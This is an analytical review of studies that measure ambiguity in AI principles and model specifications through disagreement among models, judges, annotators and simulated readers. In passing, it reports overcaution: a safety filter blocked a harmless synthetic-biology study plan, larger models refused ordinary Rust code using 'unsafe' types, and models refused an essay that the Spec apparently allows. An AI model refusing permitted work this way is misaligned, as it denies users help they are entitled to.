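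The other safeguard is human review, which catches absurd revisions more reliably than subtle ones. Seven people compared each revision with the original and scored it 1 if it mostly preserved the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. The revised song rule averaged −0.86. The selected revisions of the two rules about risks to humanity averaged 1.00, meaning all seven reviewers accepted them. The torture revision averaged only 0.43 but still passed because a majority accepted it.

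A defender can also reply that changing a rule is sometimes the right way to fill a gap. Legislatures amend unclear statutes, and nobody expects the amendment to mean exactly what the old text did. If the torture rule left open whether a pancake recipe complies, any wording that settles the question must add something. This reply works when the rulemaker has considered the new wording and wants it, but a researcher still can't infer from the later agreement that the old rule meant the same thing.

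Comparing verdicts would test a revision more strictly than comparing sentences. A researcher could take the conversations on which all twelve interpreters agreed under the original rule and count how many of those verdicts the revision reverses. A revision that only fills gaps should reverse almost none of them.

### Many principles at once

The experiments so far apply one rule at a time, but a constitution contains many. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied how the method of combining principles affects the result. They had a language model propose principles that might explain people's choices between pairs of AI responses. One such principle was to choose the response that uses bullet points for clarity. Thirty principles made up a constitution, which an "executor" then used to predict people's preferences between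 new pairs of responses.

One executor was a language model that read all the principles and chose a response. Another took a majority vote of the principles, after a model decided whether each one applied and, if so, which response it favoured. Across three datasets and six models, these two executors agreed on 73.4 per cent of new pairs. Agreement between other executors, including one that followed only the most accurate applicable principle, ranged from 67 to 84 per cent. Because Clifford and colleagues balanced the order of the responses, chance agreement should be about 50 per cent, so 73.4 per cent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.47.

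They interpret the disagreement as a measure of what the constitution leaves out. If one principle favours the more detailed response and another the more direct one, the list does not specify which matters more, so the choice depends on the executor. People's choices partly support this interpretation. The language model predicted 64.5 per cent of them and the majority vote 60.7 per cent. When the two disagreed, the language model must therefore have been right about 57 per cent of the time, so each executor made some of the mistakes.

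Still, 27 per cent is probably too high an estimate of how often reasonable interpreters of the list would differ. A majority vote counts a principle about hashtags as much as one about scientific accuracy, though few people would weigh them equally. Many of the principles applied to only a small share of the pairs, and when the votes tied, the executor always chose the response labelled A. Disagreements caused by ties therefore reflect this convention rather than a different reading of the constitution. After the researchers filtered and rewrote the principles, agreement rose to 78.4 per cent. The new principles applied to more pairs, so fewer ties may explain part of the increase.

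### Different models and repeated runs

Clifford and colleagues also gave six models the same principles one at a time. Pairs of models agreed 82.8 per cent of the time on whether a principle applied to a given pair of responses. When both judged that it applied, they agreed 72.2 per cent of the time on which response it favoured. The researchers then ran each model more than once, which amounts to the second of the five checks. A model agreed with itself 87.0 per cent of the time on whether a principle applied and 80.5 per cent of the time on which response it favoured.

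Two different models disagreed on 28 per cent of these choices, and a single model disagreed with itself across repeated runs on nearly 20 per cent. Most of the disagreement between models would therefore have appeared without any stable difference in how they read the principle. The remaining 8 points suggest, as the researchers conclude, that the models read some principles differently, but a study without repeated runs would have greatly overstated this difference.

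The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also inflated the spread. It agreed with each of the others about 66 per cent of the time on average, whereas the other five agreed with one another about 75 per cent of the time.

Rewriting the principles barely helped different models agree. Agreement on which response a principle favoured rose from 72.2 to 73.0 per cent, and agreement on whether it applied fell from 82.8 to 80.9 per cent. The rewrites were meant to produce principles that predicted people's choices well, so they do not directly test the method that He and colleagues used. But they show that a principle can become clearer by one measure without different models interpreting it more consistently, which is a reason to test the revised torture rule on models other than Qwen.

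### Judges with similar training

Developers train models towards similar ideas of a good response, so a panel may also be unanimous because its members share a habit, such as approving any polite answer. This could lower entropy considerably. Suppose each of five judges has an 80 per cent chance of answering yes. If they are independent, they will be unanimous 33 per cent of the time. If the two Qwen models always agree with each other and so do the two Gemma models, the panel has only three independent judges and will be unanimous 52 per cent of the time, though the rule is no clearer.

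Some of the evidence from He and colleagues suggests that models share habits of interpretation. In scenarios where the Narrow and Broad strategies led a model to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict the model gave without a strategy. On average across the 56 rules, all five models leaned towards the broad reading, so a panel of strict textualists might have disagreed with all of them.

However, correlated judges make disagreement look smaller than it is. A more varied panel would probably have split more often, so the objection does not weaken the finding that 20 rules often divided the panel. It is much more serious for the rewriting experiment, where all twelve interpreters were the same model and the main result was agreement.

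The figures from Clifford and colleagues provide little evidence that models from the same company interpret principles alike. Pairs of OpenAI models agreed on which response a principle favoured about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for pairs that included a model from another company. The OpenAI pairs still agreed less often when the weakest model, which was one of OpenAI's, was excluded. GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from three different companies, agreed with one another 78 to 80 per cent of the time, almost as often as a typical model agreed with itself. The principles may have been fairly clear to all three, or similar training may have given them the same habits, and the agreement rates are consistent with both explanations.

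The membership of a panel can matter even when agreement is high. *Privacy Washing* (2026) used three language models to identify contradictions within companies' privacy policies by majority vote. In one of the two collections of policies, 16 of the 33 contradictions that the panel initially confirmed were two-to-one decisions in which Google's model dissented. Requiring unanimity, or replacing one of the other models with one as cautious as Google's, could have reduced the count by almost half.

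The same study shows how a researcher can check whether agreement comes from the text. An automated classifier had been almost certain that two statements in the games company Roblox's policy contradicted each other: that it does not share video data, and that it shares usernames and email addresses with event hosts. All three judges rejected the contradiction, and each explained that the statements concerned different types of data. Anyone can compare that explanation with the policy and see that it is correct. The 56 rules in the study by He and colleagues don't allow this check, because the five models were told to give a verdict and a confidence score without any explanation.

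## Disagreement in model behaviour and in preference data

The judges in those panels had to say what a written rule required. Other researchers instead infer where written principles have gaps from how models respond to requests, or from which of two responses annotators prefer. This evidence is closer to what developers care about, since they write principles to shape behaviour, but it is less direct evidence of gaps in the principles. Two models may respond differently because a principle is open to two readings, or because one of them learned a clear principle badly.

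### Requests that set two values against each other

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that each force a trade-off between two values. (Jifan Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang of *Diverging Preferences*.) They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in the responses of Anthropic's Claude models. A model wrote a request for each pair, then rewrote it to lean heavily towards one value or the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Doing what the user asks conflicts with giving sound business advice.

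Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote two scales of possible answers, one per value, from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour). Each response then received a score on both scales. For a request x and a set of models M, disagreement is the larger of the two standard deviations:

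D(x, M) = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

One request is about whether an internet company should charge low-income areas less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Suppose five models score 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 on social equity, and 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 on business effectiveness. The standard deviations are 1.83 and 0.89, so D, the larger of the two, is 1.83. Zhang and colleagues count a D of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, a level that requires at least two models to be three or more points apart.

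Unlike entropy, this measure accounts for how far apart the answers are. However, it measures how strongly a response favours a value, which may have little to do with how the model would interpret a rule. The formula also uses one score per model, so it can't separate a lasting difference between two models from variation between runs of the same model.

At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and the disagreement extended across most of the models on more than 70,000. The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often models disagree in ordinary use.

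### Checking responses against OpenAI's Model Spec

Zhang and colleagues connected disagreement with a text by using the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. They chose it because it was the only detailed public document of this kind at the time. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each read the whole Spec, a request and one response from an OpenAI model, then labelled the response "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". The researchers flagged a response if at least two judges labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous.

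The table covers 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups. The middle row follows from the published figures for the other two.

| Outcome for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None flagged | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some flagged | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

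When the researchers instead sampled scenarios at different levels of disagreement among the OpenAI models, the share in which all five models were flagged rose from 0.7 per cent at the lowest level to 9.7 per cent at the highest.

Zhang and colleagues argue that varied responses should be more likely to include at least one that complies, so if all five fail, they suspect a problem with the Spec. But failures in general are also more common when models disagree. Among random scenarios with at least one flagged response, all five were flagged in 4.6 per cent (11 of 239), compared with 6.2 per cent (51 of 821) where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. This difference could be due to chance. Strong disagreement is therefore a good sign that some model will fail the check, but it adds little information about whether the others will fail too.

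The requests themselves may explain part of the pattern. A user's demand for a one-sided answer makes it harder for any model to comply, and may also lead models to differ in how much they accommodate it.

In 77 per cent of the scenarios in the last column, the judges accepted some responses and flagged others. This was the most common outcome and the weakest evidence of a gap in the Spec. If the judges were right, the Spec usually distinguished between the responses, and some of the models failed to follow it. Even at the highest level of disagreement, at least one response passed in about 90 per cent of scenarios.

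### Conflict and ambiguity in the Spec

The researchers also read individual cases and found a conflict between the Spec's instruction to "assume best intentions" and its safety restrictions. In this case, a user asks for information that could help either legitimate research or someone planning harm, and the Spec's list of restricted content does not mention the risk. Helping may break the safety rules, but refusing fails to assume good intentions. The two instructions contradict each other if both apply without exception. If assuming good intentions is only a presumption that gives way when the possible harm is serious, a refusal could satisfy both, and the open question is how serious the harm has to be.

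Zhang and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with the instruction to "assume an objective point of view". When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model emphasised social equity and another the market. The judges found that both responses violated the instruction, though each made a reasonable case. The researchers argue that a truly neutral position may not exist on such questions. That is plausible, but a response that set out both considerations would have been more neutral than either, so the violations may be due partly to the models and not only to the instruction's wording.

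Models can also agree on a response that violates the Spec. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers see a tension between the Spec's commitment to factual accuracy and its instruction to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. But they also point to a similar example in the Spec, where a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. If that example covers the essay, the Spec settles the case and the models were wrong to refuse.

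In another scenario, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build self-defence tools. All the models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing more. The judges accepted every response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Spec is not detailed enough to separate better answers from worse ones. The Spec leaves this choice open, but that is a fault only if OpenAI wanted to decide it.

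These examples show that the Spec has some unclear passages. They support the general method less strongly, because the researchers find a problem with the Spec when varied responses all fail, when similar responses all fail and when varied responses all pass. For a fair test, they would also need to state which results would count in the Spec's favour.

### Judges who disagree about compliance

The three judges often disagreed. Zhang and colleagues report that, of 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent, o3 35.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of responses, averaging 72.3 per cent. Chance alone would produce about 52 per cent agreement, and correcting for this gives the published kappa of 0.42.

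When three judges split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so an average pairwise agreement of 72.3 per cent means that the judges split on about 42 per cent of the responses (1.5 × 27.7). On each of those, replacing one judge could have reversed the majority.

The main result depends heavily on the decision rule. At the highest level of disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7 per cent of scenarios by majority vote of the three judges, but in 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection was enough. Requiring all three to object would give less than 9.7 per cent. The absolute rate is therefore uncertain, but the upward trend is harder to dismiss. If the judges made random mistakes equally often in every group, this would tend to shrink the differences between groups, not create them.

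Mistakes that affect a whole scenario are a greater concern. If two judges wrongly think that the Spec requires a disclaimer, they may flag all five responses for lacking one, and a majority vote would not correct the error. Such misreadings could well be more common on the contentious requests that also divide the models. Another concern is that o3 judged its own responses and those of four other OpenAI models, though it was hardly more lenient overall than Gemini.

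Zhang and colleagues examined cases where judges disagreed and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the Spec. They give three examples:

- A parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 accepted it because nothing in it was false. Claude objected that leaving out established theories made it less accurate.
- A user asked for a bank's method of assessing loan applications, and the model gave a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted this. o3 counted it as financial advice without the required disclaimer.
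- A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini thought that the Spec allowed a model to push back politely. Claude thought that the user was entitled to have family material rewritten.

The first and third are good evidence of open questions, because both judges' verdicts have some support in the Spec. The second looks more like a mistake by o3, because an explanation of how banks assess loans is not advice. Repeated runs would also help, because Clifford and colleagues found that much of the disagreement between models applying a principle also appeared when they ran one model twice.

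If the judges' disagreement shows that the Spec is open to interpretation, as the paper claims, then a two-to-one vote is weak support for the paper's claim that five models violated it. If the majority is reliable, the dissenting judge was usually wrong, and the disagreement is weaker evidence that the Spec is unclear.

### Differences in the text or in the training

In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Zhang and colleagues suspect that disagreement between models comes from the text of the principles used in training. They argue that unclear principles produce inconsistent training signals, so models end up handling the unresolved questions differently. Models trained on similar principles should therefore not diverge dramatically unless the principles are contradictory or ambiguous.

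That conclusion holds only if training conveys a clear text equally well to every model. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It reports a 2022 finding by D'Amour and colleagues that a training process can produce models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently under stress tests. Requests designed to force hard trade-offs are a kind of stress test, so models could diverge on them even if the Spec were perfectly clear.

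Some disagreements in the study have other causes and do not require a gap in any written principle. Anthropic ran Claude 4 Opus with a separate safety filter that was particularly strict about biology. The filter blocked harmless requests, such as one for a study plan in synthetic biology, and caused many of the disagreements between Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet on biological topics. Larger models also refused to write code using "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the Rust programming language, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless.

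In the table, the share of scenarios where every OpenAI model failed rises from 1.1 to 3.6 per cent when disagreement among all twelve models is strong. Seven of the twelve came from other companies, which had their own principles and training methods, and a gap in OpenAI's Spec cannot directly explain why a Claude model differs from Grok. Some requests are probably hard for models in general, although the five OpenAI models also contributed to the disagreement.

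Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their blog post that gaps in the Spec may not be the only cause, since pretraining data and training methods probably contribute too. They also note that the values came from conversations with Claude and that most of the scoring relied on Claude models.

They compare their method to query by committee, a machine learning technique in which several models make predictions and the researcher obtains the correct answer for the examples on which the models disagree. The disagreement shows which answers would be most informative for the models. The technique assumes that a correct answer exists, so it does not by itself justify inferring from disagreement that a question has no correct answer.

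*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) more modestly treats a disagreement between models as a reason to check a case, since both outputs may be valid. In one project, a wrong translation had passed as correct until a second model gave a different result. On this view, each of the 26,295 scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed still needs to be compared with the Spec.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by changing the text and keeping the training the same. A developer would train several copies of a model on the original principles, and several more on a version that fills a suspected gap. If the second group disagrees less than the first on requests the gap affects, but about as much on unrelated ones, the gap was a cause. If both groups disagree equally on the affected requests, the training is a more likely explanation.

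Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that part of this design is feasible. They trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which Spec the documents described. The text can therefore affect behaviour, but the paper does not show that an unclear text makes models disagree more.

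A test that needs fewer resources, similar to the fourth of the five checks, is to show the models the relevant passage and ask them to answer again. If they then agree, they had probably not learned the passage properly.

### Principles that agree, conflict or give no answer

Preference data usually does not record why an annotator chose a response. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare these choices with a list of principles. They call an annotator's freedom to decide which response is better "alignment discretion". They first measure conflict among the principles, which requires only one annotator.

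For each principle c, write P(c) = 1 if the first response follows it better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does or the principle is irrelevant. Every pair of responses then falls into one of three groups:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: P(c) × P(c′) = −1 for at least two principles c and c′, meaning that they favour different responses.
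- Indifference: P(c) = 0 for every principle.

Suppose the principles are to be helpful, to avoid harm and to refer people to experts. Someone with a headache asks what to do. "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" refers the person to an expert, so the principles conflict. If someone asks how to stay healthy, "Eat a balanced meal" and "Exercise regularly" may be equally good under all three principles, which is a case of indifference.

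An annotator doesn't automatically have strong discretion in Dworkin's sense when principles conflict or when they don't favour either side. Dworkin thought that a judge must weigh conflicting principles and that one side usually has the better case. When the principles don't favour either side, the annotator may be free to choose, or the list may lack a principle that matters.

Buyl and colleagues define discretion arbitrariness as the rate at which an annotator a goes against a consensus:

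DA(a) = Pr(a's choice opposes the principles | the principles are in consensus and a has a preference)

They applied these definitions to two safety preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which response each of 21 principles favoured. The last row is the consensus rate multiplied by the rate at which annotators opposed the consensus.

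| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Human choices against a consensus | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| The same, as a share of all pairs | 14.7% | 5.6% |

The principles alone left the choice undetermined for about half the pairs in HH-RLHF and 61 per cent of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Indifference was much more common than conflict in both datasets.

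### Overriding principles that annotators never saw

The 28.9 per cent measures how often the judgments of Anthropic's annotators differed from 21 principles they had not been given. The principles came from a separate project, Collective Constitutional AI, and neither dataset provides a full list of the principles behind it. Anthropic had largely let its annotators rely on their own ideas of helpfulness and harmfulness. *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior*, Harvard SEAS's summary of the research, says that annotators often override what the written rules would suggest, which could wrongly imply that they ignored their instructions.

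The rates also depend on which principles are on the list. In the headache example, suppose that avoiding harm favours neither response. If the researcher removes the principle about experts, only helpfulness favours either response, and the conflict becomes a consensus for aspirin. Choosing the response that recommends a doctor is now arbitrary by definition, though neither the request nor the responses have changed. The actual list also has a built-in conflict, because one principle puts the common good above individual rights and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

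GPT-4o's verdicts are another source of error. In one pair from HH-RLHF, a user says that some people will always be rich and others poor. One response distinguishes unequal wealth from unequal opportunity, and the other asks whether a hierarchy of classes is inevitable. GPT-4o judged that five principles about equality, rights and the common good favoured the first response, and that only the principle against giving professional advice favoured the second. Neither response gives professional advice, so that last verdict is doubtful, yet it alone changed the pair from a consensus to a conflict.

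Small errors of this kind can add up. In this example, 15 principles favoured neither response. If GPT-4o had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly finding that each of them opposed the consensus, and the errors were independent, it would report a false conflict 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even one principle can require discretion. GPT-4o opposed the consensus in less than 1 per cent of cases because it was agreeing with its own verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet opposed it in 9.3 per cent of cases on HH-RLHF, and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6 per cent.

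Those models could answer that neither response was clearly better, and the researchers then left the pair out. The human annotators for these datasets had to pick one response. Suppose annotators have no real preference on 30 per cent of consensus pairs and choose at random, but follow the consensus 90 per cent of the time on the rest. They will oppose the consensus 22 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1), and most of those choices will reflect the lack of a third option. Others will be ordinary annotation errors.

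Allowing answers other than a forced choice can change the results considerably. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of abstract values. When "equal preference" and "depends" were also allowed, the models gave one of these answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. For one Llama model, adding these options to the value comparisons raised the correlation between the values it ranked highly and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas included the options too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained.

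### Which principle wins

For pairs in conflict, Buyl and colleagues measure how often an annotator sides with one principle over another, which they call principle supremacy:

PS(c > c′) = Pr(a sides with c | c and c′ favour different responses and a has a preference)

They then give each principle a weight w, like a chess player's rating, so that the predicted chance of siding with c is

1 / (1 + e^−(w(c) − w(c′)))

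Equal weights predict an even split, and a difference of 1 predicts that c wins 73 per cent of the time.

Being helpful ranked nineteenth of the 21 principles in HH-RLHF but first in PKU-SafeRLHF. Much of this difference probably comes from the annotators' tasks. The HH-RLHF pairs come from the part of the dataset concerned with avoiding harm, whereas the general preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF combine helpfulness with safety. An annotator told to focus on harm already knows which to favour when helpfulness and safety conflict, so the full instructions may settle a choice that the principles leave open.

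The discretion discrepancy between two annotators is the share of pairs of principles that they rank in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for reversed ones and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o disagreed with the human ranking on 35.1 per cent of pairs, or about 74 of 210, and DeepSeek-V3 disagreed on 52.8 per cent, about what a random ranking would produce. On PKU-SafeRLHF, DeepSeek-V3 was closer to the human ranking than GPT-4o was, at 16.1 against 25.1 per cent. How closely a model seems to share people's priorities can therefore depend on the dataset.

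The "human annotator" in these comparisons is a group of people whose choices the researchers pooled. Researchers cannot tell from the pooled figures, or from a single round of labels, whether people have settled but opposing priorities or weigh the principles case by case. To find out, they would need several people to label the same pairs and a record of who gave each label.

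## Simulated readers tested against people and later disputes

Recruiting several people to judge every item is slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models answer as if they were different people. This is useful only if the simulated readers disagree about the same texts that people do. Disagreement among people or simulated readers would also be more useful if it predicted real disputes. That is the last of the five checks, and none of the annotation studies carried it out.

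Dong and colleagues designed the DELTA score for laws, contracts and policies, and calculated it for both simulated readers and people, so the two sets of scores can be compared directly.

### Scoring silence as well as division

Let q be a reader's answer on whether the policy permits a case, and q′ the answer on whether it prohibits it. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the reader's verdict is

x = (q + 1 − q′) / 2

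This is 1 for a case that the policy permits, 0 for one that it prohibits, and ½ if the reader answers no to both questions. If x̄ is the average verdict, disagreement on the case is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

which is twice the Gini impurity, so that it runs from 0 to 1. A policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases. Dong and colleagues show that d is the sum of two parts:

d = average of 4x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x

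The left-hand part measures indecision within readers, and the right-hand part measures differences between them. Since x can only be 0, ½ or 1, the left-hand part is the share of readers whose verdict is ½.

| Verdicts of thirty readers | Score | Indecision | Differences between readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 "permitted", 15 "prohibited" | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30 "neither" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 of each | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
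| 27 "permitted", 3 "prohibited" | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 24 "permitted", 6 "neither" | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

When all thirty readers answer "neither", as careful readers of the Ontario bullfrog rule might, the entropy of their answers is zero. But such a rule gives the person applying it no more direction than a rule that readers disagree about. A researcher looking for missing standards therefore needs a measure that, like DELTA, is high in both cases.

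However, a verdict of ½ doesn't always indicate a gap. A ban on physical violence does not mention parking, and most people would infer that the ban leaves them free to park. Some readers will answer that the policy permits parking and others will answer "neither", though they understand the ban the same way. A reader who answers yes to both questions also gets ½, which could mean that two clauses conflict or that the reader was careless.

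Dong and colleagues use the combined score in their comparisons, so a policy that divides readers can score the same as one that all readers agree does not address the question. Reporting the two parts separately would show drafters which problem they have to fix.

### A test with 20 campus speech policies

For the human test, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 alternative university speech policies. The most precise included a version of the legal test for incitement, and the vaguest included a statement that the university "affirms its commitment to truth". The 20 cases paraphrased real campus controversies, such as one about a mathematics instructor who added the word "nonviolently" to a required oath to defend the constitution.

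Thirty American adults, divided evenly among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy. Each person applied two policies to all 20 cases, so the study needed 300 people and produced 12,000 verdicts.

To simulate readers, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote descriptions of 30 people with a stake in the subject, in opposed pairs such as an administrator and a student activist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the questions as each person.

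The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 means the policies are in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two rankings put about two-thirds of all pairs of policies in the same order, compared with half expected by chance.

The published confidence interval accounts for which human readers were chosen, but not which policies. Treating the 20 policies as a random sample gives an approximate 95 per cent interval of 0.05 to 0.76, so the relationship is probably real but could be very weak. The researchers also wrote the policies to range from very vague to very precise, and drafts that differ by only a few words would probably be harder to rank.

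Adding simulated readers would do little to improve the match with people's results. When Dong and colleagues recalculated the simulated scores with only ten readers and ten cases, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 with the full simulated ranking, which was much closer than the simulation's match with people's results.

Differences in the instructions may explain some of the mismatch. People in the study were told to apply the policy as written, like a referee, and to set aside their own reactions to the speech. But the prompt for simulated readers asked how each person would answer after thinking "from their own point of view". This wording may have introduced the kind of motive that swayed the law students' readings of statutes.

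Dong and colleagues also chose a model without reasoning, partly to save money and partly because reasoning tends to make the simulated readers agree. The spread in verdicts therefore depends on the type of model as well as the policy. Random sampling also adds spread. Suppose all the simulated readers consider a case permitted, but the model gives the wrong answer to each question 10 per cent of the time. The average verdict will be about 0.9 and the score about 0.36, although the readers hold the same view. If these errors were equally common for every policy, the ranking of policies would stay the same, but the model may make more mistakes on complicated texts.

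### Asking a model how ambiguous a text is

Asking a model to rate a text's ambiguity takes less compute than simulating readers. Dong and colleagues had three models, all more capable than the one that simulated readers, rate each policy from 1 to 7 and averaged the results. In one prompt, they defined ambiguity as a lack of clarity and specificity. In the other, they asked the models to imagine concrete cases and estimate how much people with different values would disagree about them.

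The simulated readers matched human disagreement much better than either rating did. The clarity rating was only weakly related to the human scores, and the disagreement rating also matched them poorly. The average concreteness of the words, based on a dictionary of about 40,000 rated words, was almost unrelated to the human scores.

The comparison favours the simulated readers in one respect, because they judged the same 20 cases as the people did, while the models that gave ratings were given only the policies. Giving those models the cases too would show whether simulating separate readers adds anything or whether most of the benefit comes from the concrete cases.

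Dong and colleagues also built a set of policies with misleading wording. In the basic design, two groups of readers apply two policies to four cases. Both groups apply one policy the same way even though it sounds vague, while the other sounds precise but the two groups understand its main term differently.

| Does the policy allow the case? | Vague-sounding policy: group 1, group 2 | Precise-sounding policy: group 1, group 2 |
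|---|---|---|
| Case A | Yes, yes | Yes, no |
| Case B | No, no | Yes, no |
| Case C | Yes, yes | No, yes |
| Case D | No, no | No, yes |
| DELTA score with equal groups | 0 | 1 |

The expanded design used 20 policies, 32 cases and 30 simulated readers. The policies were based on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. DELTA gave its ten lowest scores to the ten vague-sounding policies, as intended. Both direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order.

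The disagreement prompt warned the models that precise-sounding language can still be ambiguous. Its example was a rule that new commercial buildings must achieve net-zero emissions, which does not specify whether a developer can comply by paying for a forest in another country.

The researchers acknowledge that they built this test to expose the weaknesses of direct ratings, and that someone could probably design examples on which DELTA fails. The test had no human readers. The descriptions of the simulated readers included how they understood the disputed terms, information the rating models were not given. DELTA's success therefore mainly shows that the simulated readers followed their descriptions. The direct ratings' failure is more informative, because it shows that models can rate a rule as clear because it sounds precise.

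### Why scores apply only within one study

A DELTA score is meaningful only relative to the cases and readers that produced it. If readers agree completely about a policy in 18 of 20 cases and divide evenly on the other two, the policy scores 0.10. The same wording scores 0.50 on a set in which half the cases divide readers evenly.

The mix of readers matters just as much. In the table above, the precise-sounding policy scores 1 when the groups are equal in size, 0.64 when four-fifths of the readers belong to one group, and 0 when they all do. A drafter can use DELTA to compare versions of a rule, but a general standard such as "rewrite anything above 0.4" would be meaningless.

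When a model writes the cases, a policy's score can depend on the other policies in the set. GPT-5 takes two policies at a time and writes scenarios that comply with one but violate the other. Adding a policy about a new issue would produce cases on that issue, which could change every other policy's score. The campus test avoided this problem by using real controversies.

Simulated readers may also come from the wrong population. For a British debate about reducing the number of prisoners, GPT-5 invented a homeowner in Michigan who would support the idea only if the savings appeared on her property tax bill. The prompt did not include the debate's location.

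These limits also affect another result from Dong and colleagues, who used simulated scores to test whether ambiguous statements win broader support because people can read them in different ways. They found no reliable sign of this in four online consultations in Taiwan and Austria. In British discussion groups that began divided, fewer people strongly agreed with higher-scoring statements and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while opposition changed little.

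But nobody has compared the simulated scores for these statements with human ones. If the two match no better than they did in the campus test, and the errors are independent, a true correlation of 0.30 between ambiguity and support would show up as about 0.14. A modest benefit could therefore have gone unnoticed.

### The same question in nine wordings

A simulated reader's answer may also depend on how the researcher words the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this with 138 hypothetical insurance claims. In one, a car policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the driver's GPS. The researchers asked 15 models whether ordinary speakers of English would consider each claim covered.

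They worded the question in nine ways. For example, they changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", asked whether the claim was not covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and offered two labelled options. Of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 claims, only nine produced the same verdict under every wording, compared with about eight expected from tossing a coin for each answer.

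That comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, since a model that answers yes to everything will contradict itself when the question is reversed. Three models each gave the same verdict on all 138 claims when asked the basic question. This pattern has nothing to do with insurance contracts, but a researcher who treated the nine wordings as nine readers would count the resulting contradictions as disagreement about the contract.

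GPT-4 was the most stable model, giving the same verdict in at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 of the claims. About 18 per cent of its answers went against its majority verdict. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as one that asks whether the reader disagrees with the statement that someone is not covered.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) criticizes an earlier study of rewording by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi for reporting how much models' answers varied but not how often the final verdict changed. A model's probability of "covered" can move between 0.60 and 0.95 without changing the verdict, while a move from 0.48 to 0.52 reverses it. Purushothama and colleagues counted verdicts, so their results show that rewording often did reverse them.

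### Predicting people's majority and predicting their spread

The human answers to the insurance questions came from *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023), in which about 30 people judged each claim. Purushothama and colleagues compared the share of people who answered "covered" with how strongly each model favoured that answer, using R², the proportion of variation between claims that a straight-line relationship accounts for.

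GPT-4 reached an R² of 0.60 with its best wording, and the largest instruction-tuned Llama model reached 0.52. No other model exceeded 0.27. When the researchers chose the cutoff that best fitted the human data, GPT-4's answers matched the majority view on 83 per cent of claims. Always answering "covered" would have matched it on 61 per cent.

One of GPT-4's errors concerned an insurance policy that covered damage from a sudden flow of water. A sculptor had filled her bath with paint, and the bath cracked. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17 per cent of people did.

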